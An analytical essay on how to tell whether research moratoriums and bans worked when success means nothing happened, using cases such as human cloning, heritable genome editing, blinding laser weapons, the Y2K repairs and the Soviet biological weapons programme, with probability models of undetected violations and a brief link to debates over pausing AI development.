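# How to tell whether a research moratorium or ban worked when success means that nothing happened

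## Restraints that succeed when nothing happens

Governments and scientific bodies sometimes decide that a line of research should stop, or that nobody should build a particular technology. When people keep to such a decision, there is little to observe. No cloned child appears, and no army blinds its enemy's soldiers with lasers. But the record would look the same if nobody had wanted to do these things, or if nobody had known how.

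The law professor Henry Greely (2020) described a clear example in *Human reproductive cloning*. Scientists had been able to clone human embryos for nearly seven years, yet as far as Greely knew, no one had made a cloned baby or tried to. Greely was most surprised that no one had even announced a plan to make one, as several people had in the years after 1997, when the world learned of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Greely compared this silence to that of the dog in the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", which did nothing in the night-time. Laws were at best part of the explanation, since many countries had never passed one against reproductive cloning. Greely called the matter "a real mystery" and asked readers to help explain it.

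### Three restraints and some terms

A *research restraint* is a decision, rule or shared norm against pursuing a line of research or a technology that someone might otherwise pursue. The restraints on cloning, heritable genome editing and blinding laser weapons raise Greely's puzzle in different ways.

In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place a cloned embryo in a woman's womb for her to carry to term. Many governments outlawed this after the news about Dolly the sheep. Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences* cites a United Nations University report of more than 50 national bans by November 2007. No binding worldwide treaty exists. According to *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017), the UN General Assembly began work on one in 2001, but states disagreed over whether it should also cover cloning embryos for research. In March 2005 they settled for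 a non-binding declaration, which passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo, so that the resulting child can pass the change on. The restraint on it has no single starting date. Unlike the restraint on cloning, it has a confirmed breach, by the Chinese scientist He Jiankui in 2018. *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2021) reports that 96 of 106 countries surveyed had laws, guidelines or other policy documents relevant to the practice, though such documents do not always prohibit it. In May 2025, three professional and industry bodies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They repeated this position that November,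 after news of commercial efforts to normalize the practice (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). Such efforts continue, and *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports on one by Origin Genomics, a New York startup that hopes to prove the benefits outweigh the risks.

The third case is the ban on laser weapons designed to blind. States adopted the protocol in Vienna on 13 October 1995, and it entered into force on 30 July 1998. The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* lists 109 parties. The protocol prohibits the use and transfer of these weapons, according to the Red Cross announcement in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998).

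A *moratorium* is a restraint meant to be temporary, whether voluntary or legally binding, such as the ten-year proposal on genome editing. A *ban*, such as the laser protocol, has no planned end. Some proposals are harder to classify. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Cellular reprogramming and bans on reproductive cloning* quotes a statement that would keep a cloning ban in place "indefinitely", until there is persuasive evidence of safety and society agrees to cloning. This is still a ban because it has no planned end.

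The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the restraint, everything else being the same. Nobody can observe it, and it depends on what counts as the restraint. If the restraint is one country's law against cloning, the counterfactual is a world with the same laboratories, infertile couples and public distaste for cloned babies, but without the law. That world may well contain no clones either. If the restraint is the whole norm against cloning, including the distaste, a cloned child is much easier to imagine in the counterfactual. Two people could agree on every fact about cloning and still disagree about whether "the restraint" worked, because they imagine removing different things.

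### The argument from absence

People who look at a clean record and conclude "nobody did it, so the restraint worked" rely on four premises, usually without stating them:

1. Someone was able to do it.
2. Someone wanted to do it.
3. We would know if anyone had done it.
4. The restraint is what stopped them.

If all four are true, the conclusion follows. If any one is false, the clean record alone is no reason to credit the restraint.

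The first question is whether anyone was able to do what the ban forbids, because a ban on something impossible is never broken. Nobody managed to clone a human embryo until about 2013, so the cloning laws of the late 1990s would have gone unbroken for about fifteen years even if they had deterred no one. A ban on something nobody wants to do will also be obeyed whether or not it has any effect. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of eating sand, which almost everyone avoids because it is in almost nobody's interest. Even when some people want to do the banned thing and others are able to, it won't happen until they find each other, as with a billionaire who wants a clone and a laboratory that could make one.

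The third premise is about secrecy, and it is much stronger in some fields than in others. A cloned child would look like any other child, and the parents and the clinic would have good reasons to keep quiet. An army that blinded hundreds of enemy soldiers would find it much harder to hide. The fourth premise is about cause. Researchers may have dropped an idea because a better method came along, or because their colleagues would have shunned them regardless of the law.

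A restraint can work by changing what people are able to do or what they want to do. If a ban keeps clinics from practising a technique, nobody becomes good at it, and years later the lack of skill can be mistaken for a natural limit. If a norm persuades young scientists that editing embryos is shameful, few of them will want to try. The premises about ability and desire should therefore be read as claims that, without the restraint, someone would have been able to do the research and would have wanted to. That makes them harder to check, because what people can do and want to do today is only a rough guide.

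Claims about restraint tend to skip a premise or two. Castro (2026), in *The researchers who achieved Chile's first cloned horse*, reported on two scientists whose team had cloned a polo pony. The headline quoted them as saying that cloning humans would not be complicated and that the only limitation is ethical. Their remark addresses whether scientists could clone a human and what stops them, but not whether anyone wants a cloned child or whether we would hear of one. Even their view on ability is the opinion of people who clone horses and cattle, and a healthy foal is weak evidence about human pregnancies. Each premise needs its own evidence, which comes from testing it separately on the cases most likely to disprove it.

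### Two opposite errors and the year-2000 bug

Without such tests, people tend to err whenever nothing happens, either by crediting the rule or by taking the lack of harm as proof that the rule was needless. People made both errors about the year-2000 computer bug, or Y2K. The response to Y2K was a repair programme rather than a research restraint, but it raised the same problem because an expensive precaution preceded a non-event.

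Programmers had long saved storage space by writing years with two digits, so on 1 January 2000 a computer might read the year as 1900. Governments and companies spent the late 1990s checking and rewriting code. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, cites estimates that this work cost about $100 billion in the United States and $500 billion worldwide. People reported hundreds of faults when the date arrived, but most were quickly corrected and none caused serious disruption. Quiggin later recalled in *Y2K* that "everyone claimed victory".

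John Koskinen, who coordinated the White House's preparations, made the first error within weeks. He told an interviewer that the smooth date change was a sign that the repairs had succeeded, not that the problem had been minor (USINFO, 2000). He may have been right about the repairs, but a minor problem would have led to an equally smooth New Year. The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) explains in *The Y2K scare* why people in such positions lean this way. Anyone who recommended full repairs ran little risk, because they could always attribute an uneventful New Year to the repairs. Someone who instead recommended fixing faults as they appeared would gain only modestly from the savings and risked being blamed for any serious failure. Officials who administer a research ban are in much the same position.

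The second error spread soon afterwards. According to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, people came to believe that the danger had been exaggerated, perhaps to guarantee programmers a giant payday. The quiet New Year alone supports this inference no better than it supports Koskinen's, since successful repairs would also have led to a quiet New Year.

Quiggin, a sceptic before the event, made a better argument by comparing places that had spent a lot on Y2K with places that had spent little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated, with months to go, that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the bug was. Italy repaired only critical systems, and most advocates of a serious effort thought even those repairs inadequate. The British body Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for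 five weeks around the New Year. But Italy had no more trouble than Australia, where the official estimate of spending was A$12 billion. Small businesses and schools that had made no repairs also reopened with few problems.

One defence of the repairs was that the countries that lagged relied less on computers. Quiggin accepts that this might be true of very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that countries with old mainframes and old code should have suffered most if the usual account of the bug was correct. The small businesses also weaken this defence, because many operated in the same highly computerised economies as the companies that had paid for repairs.

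The other reply was that the laggards benefited from everyone else's work. The Senate committee, which judged the American spending necessary, admitted that the calm abroad was "somewhat surprising" and thought observers had underestimated how much repair work took place in the last two months of 1999. Late starters could use tools and lessons from earlier starters. Multinational companies had fixed their foreign sites and influenced their hosts, and many organisations had extra staff standing by or switched to manual operation. The Conversation adds that software patches went out worldwide, which protected people who had not prepared. On this view, Italy does not show what would have happened without repairs, because it benefited from work done elsewhere. Quiggin answers that free-riding is hard to reconcile with the claim that someone had to check vast numbers of devices individually, and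 asks why Australia should not have done the same if it worked so well.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The comparison with Italy is good evidence that much of Australia's spending achieved little, given that the rest of the world carried on with repairs. It doesn't show what would have happened if nobody anywhere had repaired anything. Koskinen's argument depends on that scenario, which no country experienced.

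Direct tests of the equipment were more informative about the size of the danger. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips, the small processors inside machinery, to fail. According to the Senate committee, analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the figure at 0.001 per cent, 2,000 to 3,000 times lower. *Why The Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (2017), an account of a conference held to explain the calm, also reports that fewer embedded systems were vulnerable than people had feared. This evidence does not depend on how the New Year went, so using it avoids both errors.

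The calm was also partly due to under-reporting. The Senate committee noted that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, listed no incidents on the official international website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Companies and governments had no incentive to publicise faults they could fix quietly.

Cloning allows a comparison like the Italian one. Many countries never banned it, and no clones are known to have appeared in them either. The bans elsewhere might have been needless, or disapproval may cross borders as the software patches did. A scientist in a country with no cloning law may still feel pressure to follow the norm against it in order to publish in foreign journals and work with foreign colleagues.

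### Why the question matters for AI

Advocates of slowing or pausing AI development cite restraints like these as precedents. Grace lists human cloning and the genetic manipulation of humans among technologies that probably have substantial economic value, but whose progress or uptake seems to have been much slower than it could have been because of concerns about safety or ethics. Sceptics reply that hardly anyone wanted those technologies, so their absence is a poor guide to restraining one that companies and governments want badly. Grace allows for this possibility in the case of weapons of mass destruction, also on the list, adding that "maybe these just aren't useful". Grace also argues that a lack of demand could be enough by itself, because an AI system likely to destroy the world would be worthless to its makers, and people who understood this would have no reason to build it. That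 may be true, but it would not help anyone decide whether to adopt a pause, because a pause is a rule for people who do want to go ahead. If hardly anyone wanted a cloned baby, decades without one are no evidence that a rule can restrain people who expect to profit from breaking it.

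## What it means for a restraint to have worked

Someone who says a ban on cloning worked could mean that people obeyed it, that it changed what they did, that it achieved what the people who wrote it wanted, or that the world is better off for having it. Evidence for one of these claims is often little help in judging the others.

### Compliance, effect, purpose and benefit

*Compliance* is behaviour that matches the rule, whatever the reason. The *attributable effect* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the rule. A rule achieves its *purpose* if it prevents the harm its makers feared. Its *net benefit* is its benefits minus its losses, including the value of research that nobody did.

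Laboratories can comply fully with a ban that has no effect. Suppose a government fears a wheat epidemic and bans experiments that make a wheat fungus spread more easily. If no laboratory had planned such experiments, every laboratory complies, but the ban doesn't change what any of them do.

Suppose that three laboratories had planned experiments on a fungus and a ban stops all three. The ban has had an effect. But if a laboratory abroad does the same work and its fungus escapes and causes the epidemic that the ban was meant to prevent, the ban has not achieved its purpose.

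Finally, suppose that no foreign laboratory is interested in the banned experiments, and the ban averts an epidemic that would have cost farmers $50 million. The ban has achieved its purpose, but those experiments would also have shown breeders how to make resistant wheat worth $200 million, so the country is $150 million worse off.

Countries can comply with a treaty that has little effect. In *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, Kal Raustiala (2000) gives the example of the international whaling agreements, which for most of their history set quotas that roughly matched what the whaling industry wanted to catch. The quotas changed almost nothing, even though compliance appeared nearly perfect until evidence emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures.

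A rule can also have an effect when people fail to comply with it. Los Angeles struggled for decades to meet American air quality standards and failed. But while it could exceed the ozone limit on 180 days a year in the late 1980s, the estimate for 1999 was under 60. Raustiala thinks the law contributed, though other things may have helped. A demanding rule that people often break can change more than an easy one that everybody keeps, and very high compliance may be a sign that a rule requires little.

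Some scholars concluded from such cases that compliance was not worth studying. Putnam (2019), in *Resurrecting Compliance*, calls this an over-correction that makes it harder to see how law affects behaviour. Compliance with a research restraint has the advantage of being at least partly observable, unlike the restraint's effect.

### Why nobody can observe the effect

The effect of a restraint over some period is

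effect = Y₀ − Y₁

where Y₀ is the number of restrained acts that would have occurred without the restraint and Y₁ is the number that occurred with it. If the record is clean and nobody has broken the rule in secret, Y₁ is zero. The effect is then simply Y₀, which belongs to a world that never existed.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a restraint. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The textbook chapter *Problem of causal inference* illustrates it with a patient called Joyce, who lives for four more years after standard treatment. She would have died after one year with a new kind of surgery, but nobody can know that from watching her. Doctors can partly solve the problem by giving many patients different treatments and comparing the average results. Researchers can't do the same for a worldwide norm against cloning, because there is no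 second world without the norm to compare with ours.

Political scientists have suggested rough substitutes for Y₀. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, measure a treaty's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. One can estimate this baseline from the situation when they signed, or by projecting the earlier yearly trend. Both methods are reasonable for tariffs or pollution. But if nobody has ever used a technology, both give a Y₀ of zero, so every ban on it appears useless, even one adopted a month before the technology would first have been used.

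Y₀ also depends on what would have replaced the restraint. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, ask what a speeding driver would have done if he had not been driving ten miles over the limit. He might have driven at another speed or played golf instead. The usual legal solution is to imagine only the condition in question removed and everything else unchanged. For a treaty, this means imagining that states signed nothing, even though they might have been more likely to sign a weaker treaty.

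### Delay and events that have not happened yet

Another way to judge a restraint is by the time it gained:

delay = T₁ − T₀

T₁ is the date when an act the restraint was meant to prevent first happens with the restraint in place, and T₀ is the date when it would first have happened without the restraint. T₀ is never observed, and T₁ is unknown until such an act happens.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a study ends before all the patients have died. *Lecture 5*, a set of course notes on survival analysis, describes a cancer study that lasts ten years. If a patient has not died of the cancer by the end, the researchers know only that the time to such a death is more than ten years. Statisticians call this *right-censoring*.

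Suppose that without any restraint the first cloned child would have been born in December 2016. If there is still none in December 2026, the restraint has delayed the birth by more than ten years. The delay may turn out to be eleven years, or a cloned child may never be born. "Prevented" therefore usually means "delayed so far". If the first birth would not have happened until 2035 even without the restraint, the restraint has not delayed anything yet.

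A delay becomes prevention if the reason for the act disappears before the restraint does. Couples who want cloning because they are infertile might lose interest if another treatment gave them genetically related children. But a delay can matter even if the act eventually happens. Collins explains in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption* that the philosopher David Lewis came to define causal influence in terms of how one event's occurrence, timing and manner depend on another event. On that view, a restraint that postpones the first cloned child by ten years has influenced events, just as postponing a seminar influences it even though it still takes place.

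Right-censoring can also distort comparisons between restraints. Averaging only the broken ones underestimates how long restraints last, because some of the most durable are still unbroken.

### Prevention, reduction and displacement

A restraint *prevents* an act if the act would otherwise have happened and now never does. It *reduces* the act if the act happens less often than it otherwise would. It *displaces* the act if the activity moves to another place, another actor or a close substitute. The same history can look like a success or a failure depending on which of these effects one measures.

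Suppose country A bans a fertility procedure on 1 January 2010 and its neighbour B does not. Without the ban, clinics in A would have performed ten procedures a year from the start of 2012, and clinics in B five a year. With the ban, A has none until 2020, when a few clinics begin to break the law and perform two a year. Patients from A travel to B, where clinics perform 14 a year from 2012. The results at the end of 2024 are as follows.

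| | Without the ban | With the ban | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First procedure in A | 2012 | 2020 | 8 years later |
| First procedure anywhere | 2012 | 2012 | None |
| Procedures in A | 130 | 10 | 120 fewer |
| Procedures in B | 65 | 182 | 117 more |
| Procedures in both countries | 195 | 192 | 3 fewer |

The ban delayed the procedure in A by eight years and reduced the number performed there by 92 per cent, but did not prevent it altogether. Across both countries, the ban caused no delay and reduced the total by under 2 per cent, because 117 of the 120 procedures that A avoided took place in B. The ban largely succeeded if its purpose was to keep A's doctors out of a practice that its citizens found repugnant, but almost completely failed if it was meant to protect children from a dangerous procedure.

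Displacement isn't always a failure. If the ban had moved patients to a safer treatment, that might have been exactly what its authors wanted.

### When two causes would each have been enough

A country might ban reproductive cloning at a time when cloning is also too difficult for anyone there to do. The absence of cloned children would then be *overdetermined*, because either the ban or the difficulty would have been enough to ensure it.

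Under the usual "but for" test, something is a cause if the result would not have happened without it. There would still be no clones without the ban, because nobody could make one, or without the difficulty, provided everyone obeyed the ban. By this test neither caused the absence of clones, which is strange, since with neither in place there might well have been clones.

Wright and Puppe discuss the same problem using the example of two fires that merge and burn down a house, either of which would have destroyed it alone. Courts generally treat both fires as causes. In 1985 Wright proposed a test that gives the same result, building on work by the legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, something is a cause if it is a *necessary element of a sufficient set*, or NESS. To apply it, one lists conditions that were actually present and were together enough to produce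 the result. A condition on the list is a cause if the rest of the list would not have been enough.

For the house, one such list contains the first fire, oxygen, dry fuel and the house itself, but not the second fire. Without the first fire, the other items on the list would not be enough to burn the house, so the first fire is a cause. The second fire is also a cause, because the same is true of a list that contains it instead of the first. Fumerton and Kress (2001) report in *Causation and the Law* that most scholars consider Wright's analysis an improvement on Hart and Honoré's.

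In the cloning example, the ban and everyone's willingness to obey it are together enough to prevent cloning. Willingness to obey would not prevent it without a ban, so the ban can count as a cause. The technical difficulty can also count as a cause, for a similar reason.

However, the conditions on the list must really have operated. If the first fire destroys the house before the second arrives, the second is not a cause, because no house is left to burn. Some bans may be like the second fire. If a team gives up because its cloned embryos keep dying in the dish, it never has to decide whether to break a law against placing one in a womb.

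In Wright's view, a piece of information contributed to a decision if the person considered it and it counted in favour of what they decided. Letters, minutes or interviews in which scientists gave the law as a reason for stopping would therefore be evidence that the law was a cause, even if they had other sufficient reasons.

Wright's test does not make the ban's effect any larger, because Y₀ and Y₁ are both zero as long as cloning remains too difficult. Wright and Puppe draw a similar distinction in law, where someone may have caused an injury but escape responsibility because it would almost certainly have happened anyway. A historian explaining why there are no clones might credit both the ban and the difficulty, but a government deciding whether to keep the ban should ask the "but for" question, because it needs to know what would change without the ban.

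Some philosophers also defend the simple counterfactual test as an account of causation itself. Northcott's *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation* presents cases with a backup cause in which people's intuitions do not go against the test, and reports experimental confirmation of this.

### The insurance argument

A ban that makes no difference while cloning is difficult could start to matter once cloning becomes easy. Its defenders can therefore compare it to insurance, which is worth buying before there is a fire. The 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory, for instance, was in place for decades before anyone could keep an embryo alive that long.

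One reason to adopt a rule early is that people find it easier to accept a limit before their careers or companies depend on crossing it. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, describes a related argument that international agreements can constrain governments when they are tempted to pursue short-term interests at the expense of larger long-term gains.

But a rule that is easy to obey now may not hold later. After the Soviet Union collapsed, economic output in its former republics fell, and so did pollution, so they happened to comply perfectly with many environmental treaties. Raustiala, writing in 2000, expected violations when these economies recovered and compliance began to require effort, unless they also changed how they produced things.

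The insurance argument also has a logical weakness, because its defenders can interpret any result in the rule's favor. If nothing happens, they can say that the rule will matter later, and if someone breaks it, they can say that there would otherwise have been more violations. To avoid this, they need to state in advance when the rule should begin preventing research that would otherwise go ahead.

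Supporters of a human cloning ban might say that it should start to constrain clinics once half of all cloned monkey embryos placed in a womb lead to healthy births, and that without the ban they would then expect an attempt in humans within five years. If clinics go ahead anyway, the ban has failed. If five years pass without an attempt, the ban has passed a test that it could have failed, though other explanations remain possible. A threshold based on animals is better than one based on human pregnancies, because the ban could keep doctors from ever reaching a human threshold.

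Defenders should also give probabilities. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the condition will be met within 20 years, and a 50 per cent chance that the rule will then hold. The rule has a 10 per cent chance of preventing the harm, so it is worth keeping if its drawbacks amount to less than a tenth of that harm. If the condition is not met in those 20 years, the rule may still have been a sensible precaution, as fire insurance is for a house that never burns. But its defenders should then consider whether 20 per cent was too high.

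### A law, a funding rule and a norm

So far "the restraint" has mostly meant a single ban, but in practice a law often coincides with a funding body's refusal to pay for the work and a professional norm against doing it. Suppose scientists would perform 20 experiments of some kind with none of these restraints in place, 12 with any one of them, and zero with any two.

With the law, the funding rule and the norm all in place, there are no experiments. Removing any one of them changes nothing, because the other two are enough. Each therefore has no effect given the other two, but together they prevent 20 experiments. A government that studied them one at a time could conclude that all three were useless and abolish them together, and 20 experiments would follow.

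*Overdetermining Causes* describes the same result for two rocks that hit a window when either would have broken it. Under a simple "but for" analysis, the pair is a cause but neither rock alone is. Under Wright's test, each rock can count as a cause. Wright and Puppe consider three people who vote for a proposal that needs only two votes. No single vote was necessary or enough alone, but each is a cause because it makes a majority with one of the others. By the same reasoning, the law, the funding rule and the norm can each be a cause of the absence, even though removing any one of them would change nothing.

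Laws and norms are also hard to separate because they influence each other. In the 1990s Montana replaced its daytime speed limit with a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed. Raustiala, drawing on a study by the legal scholars Robert King and Cass Sunstein, reports that most residents drove much as before. The share of drivers going faster than 80 miles per hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent in the first months, and most of these drivers were from out of state. This suggests that the old limit had little effect on residents, who had their own norms about speed, and more effect on visitors.

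But some Montanans may have kept using the old limit as a guide to what was reasonable. If so, part of the law's effect outlasted the law, so the change after repeal understates the full effect. Repealing a cloning ban might likewise change little at first if scientists still felt the disapproval of cloning that the ban had helped create.

Which effect matters depends on the decision. A legislature considering repeal needs to know what the law adds to the funding rule and the norm, which in the invented example is nothing. Someone who wants a new law in a field with no such rule or norm should not expect it to do what all three did together. In the example, a law on its own would stop eight of the 20 experiments.

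## How much an absence proves

A clean record means only that people have not heard of a violation, though in the comparisons so far we have mostly taken it to mean that nobody broke the rule. How much anyone can conclude from it depends on how likely people would have been to hear of a violation, and on how many there would have been without the restraint.

### Absence of evidence

People who suspect a secret often say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US Secretary of Defense, said this at NATO headquarters in June 2002, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. His talking points for the meeting also included the claim that absolute proof could not be a precondition for action.

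In a 2009 paper, the philosopher Elliott Sober tested the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" using the law of likelihood. This principle treats an observation as evidence for whichever hypothesis makes it more probable. If a secret cloning clinic existed, there might be a 30 per cent chance that the public would know by now. The probability that the public knows of no clinic is therefore 70 per cent if the clinic exists and 100 per cent if it does not. The *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another, is 100 divided by 70, or about 1.4, in favour of there being no clinic.

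Silence is therefore evidence of absence whenever a violation had some chance of coming to light, but it can be very weak. If the chance of hearing about the clinic were only 1 per cent, the ratio would be 1.01, and the saying would be right for practical purposes. Sober's main example is the fossil record. A fossil intermediate between two living species is evidence that they share an ancestor, so the failure to find one must be evidence that they don't. This is weak evidence because few animals leave fossils and people have dug up only a small part of those. Sober also discusses fishing with a net whose mesh is too wide to hold small fish. Catching none in that net is no evidence about whether the lake contains any.

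The saying is easier to defend if "evidence" means something that people with different opinions would all have to accept. Silence would then count as evidence only where the chance of detection has an objective basis. Seismologists can measure how small an explosion their instruments detect. But the 30 per cent figure for the secret clinic is a guess, and someone who guessed 1 per cent would not be obviously wrong.

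### The chance of a clean record

A simple model shows how the chance of detection combines with other quantities. Let *r* be the number of violations per year. *Exposure*, or *E*, is the number of years during which someone was able to commit the restrained act. The *detection probability*, *d*, is the chance that a violation, had it occurred, would be publicly known by now. Over the whole period one would expect *rE* violations, of which *rdE* would be known. The chance that none is known is

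P(no known violation) = exp(−r·d·E)

This formula comes from dividing the period into *n* short intervals, each with a chance of about *rdE/n* of containing a violation that comes to light. The chance that no interval contains one is (1 − *rdE/n*)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−*rdE*) as the intervals become shorter.

Suppose clinics have been able to perform a procedure for eight years, and any violation had an 80 per cent chance of being public by now. The product *dE* is 6.4 years. If clinics broke the rule once a year on average, the chance of no known violations would be exp(−6.4), or about 1 in 600. If they broke it once every ten years on average, it would be exp(−0.64), or 53 per cent.

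The formula also gives an upper bound on the rate. Setting the chance of a clean record at 5 per cent gives

exp(−6.4r) = 0.05, so r = 3.0/6.4 ≈ 0.47 a year

If the true rate were higher than about 3 divided by *dE*, a clean record would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Statisticians call this rate a 95 per cent upper bound. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded, and is the same whatever the values of *d* and *E*.

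Medical statisticians use the *rule of three* to estimate how common a side effect could be when no patient in a trial has had it. If none of *n* patients has the side effect, the 95 per cent upper bound on its probability *p* comes from (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small. After a trial of 1,500 patients with no cases, doctors can say with 95 per cent confidence that the side effect occurs in fewer than 1 patient in 500.

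The bound for the eight quiet years is not very reassuring, because a rate of 0.47 a year is nearly one violation every two years. With the same detection probability, it would take about 37 years without a detected violation to lower the bound to one violation in ten years.

### Why the baseline rate matters

A low rate of violations is a sign that the restraint achieved something only if that rate is lower than the *baseline rate*, which is how often the restrained act would have occurred per year without the restraint.

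Consider two hypotheses about the same eight years. On one, the restraint cut the rate to 0.02 a year, or one violation in fifty years. On the other, it changed nothing, so the rate stayed at the baseline. If the baseline was 0.1 a year, the likelihood ratio is

exp(−6.4 × 0.02) / exp(−6.4 × 0.1) = 0.88/0.53 ≈ 1.7

Someone who began with even odds between the two hypotheses should now give effective restraint a probability of 1.7/2.7, or about 63 per cent, so eight years without an event have barely changed this person's view. But if the baseline was 1 event a year, the ratio is about 530, and the same person should be more than 99 per cent sure that the restraint was effective.

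The table repeats the calculation for other detection probabilities, still with eight years of exposure.

| Detection probability | Upper bound on the yearly rate | Ratio if the baseline was 0.1 a year | Ratio if the baseline was 1 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 1.9 | 2,500 |
| 0.8 | 0.47 | 1.7 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.4 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

If the baseline rate of violations is low, the likelihood ratio stays below 2 even with perfect detection. Better surveillance cannot help much, because eight years without a violation would have been unsurprising even if the ban had no effect.

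The ratio of 530 is also easy to misuse, since it applies only to someone who already knows that the baseline was 1 a year. Suppose a third person considers three possibilities equally likely: (1) the baseline was 1 and the restraint cut it to 0.02, (2) the baseline was 1 and the restraint did nothing, or (3) the baseline was already 0.02 and the restraint did nothing. Eight quiet years practically rule out the second possibility, but they don't help in choosing between the first and third, because the rate under restraint is 0.02 in both. This person ends up thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the restraint worked and a 50 per cent chance that it banned something hardly anyone would have done.

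An absence of reported cases measures how often the restricted research happens while the rule is in force. Evidence about how often it would have happened without the rule has to come from elsewhere, such as attempts before the rule existed, places that never adopted it, or what people with the means to do the research said they wanted.

### Limits of the model

The formula requires a constant rate, and rates rarely stay constant. A procedure may be difficult and expensive for years and then become easy. Suppose the rate was 0.1 a year for seven years and jumped to 1.2 in the eighth. With a detection probability of 0.8, the chance of detecting nothing over the eight years is still 22 per cent. The bound of 0.47 applies to the average over that period, so the current rate could be well above it.

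Exposure is easy to overstate if you count years in which nobody could have broken the rule. Those years add nothing to *E*, so a cloning law passed in 1998 had accumulated almost no exposure by 2012.

The model also assumes that violations are independent, although one clinic's success may encourage others. Suppose violations average one a year but come in bursts of ten, about one burst a decade. Even with perfect detection, the chance of eight years without a violation is then 45 per cent, compared with 1 in 3,000 if violations were independent.

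Uncertainty about *d* can weaken the evidence even more. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that *d* is 0.8 and that violators have learned to hide so well that it is only 0.05. With a baseline of 1 a year, the likelihood ratio falls from 530 to 2.8. If there is a probability *q* that violations would be completely invisible, the ratio can't rise above 1/*q*, however long the period without a detected violation. An observer who allows a 10 per cent chance of perfect concealment therefore can't get a ratio above 10, even after a century.

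The chance of detecting a violation varies widely between fields. A journalist exposed He Jiankui's work in 2018, the year the first gene-edited children were born, but a government with secret laboratories can hide its work for far longer.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it on 10 April 1972. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971. The programme violated the treaty from the time it entered into force in March 1975.

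Nothing in the treaty would have helped anyone find out. Britain's draft had provided for inspections, but the American and Soviet negotiators removed them.

Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in the Soviet bioweapons programme, besides a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants stood ready for wartime and could together begin producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. Much of the work took place under the cover of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites an estimate of about 70,000 staff by Kenneth Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat. Biopreparat alone employed some 40,000 people, about 9,000 of them scientists and engineers.

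The Soviet biological weapons program did not leak quickly, even though many people shared the secret. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes a history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who describe American intelligence on the program in the 1970s as "meager and often of dubious value". It improved only a little in the 1980s.

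According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, the programme had a higher classification than even the nuclear weapons programme because, unlike the nuclear programme, it was illegal under international law. Few people held the special clearance, and probably only a handful of officers on the General Staff knew that anyone was considering the expansion. The words "biology" and "biological" appear nowhere in a two-volume study of military strategy for which researchers interviewed former senior Soviet planners between 1990 and 1993. The programme was also easy to disguise, since a vaccine factory looks much like a biological weapons factory. Hidden AI development might similarly look like ordinary computing.

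The programme did produce one conspicuous sign of its existence, an anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million, in April and May 1979. Reports reached the Western press early in 1980. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American agencies blamed spores from a military laboratory in the city.

*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how long it took to settle what caused the outbreak. In 1988, Soviet doctors visiting the United States presented figures for 96 patients and said that most had caught the disease by eating infected meat. The members of Meselson's team who attended found this plausible but thought it needed more evidence. The team could not study the outbreak in Sverdlovsk itself until June 1992.

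The KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records, so the researchers reconstructed the outbreak from an official list of 68 dead, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, the cemetery's grave markers, and interviews with survivors and the families and friends of the dead. They identified both a home and a workplace for 66 patients and mapped where each had probably been in the daytime during the first week of April. Sixty of them fell in a narrow zone that ran from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

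Five of the patients lived and worked outside the zone but had attended army reserve classes inside it that began on Monday 2 April. From then until the first recorded illnesses, the wind blew along the line only on that Monday. For the rest of April it blew from that direction in fewer than 2 per cent of weather reports. Meselson and colleagues concluded that the laboratory had released an aerosol of anthrax.

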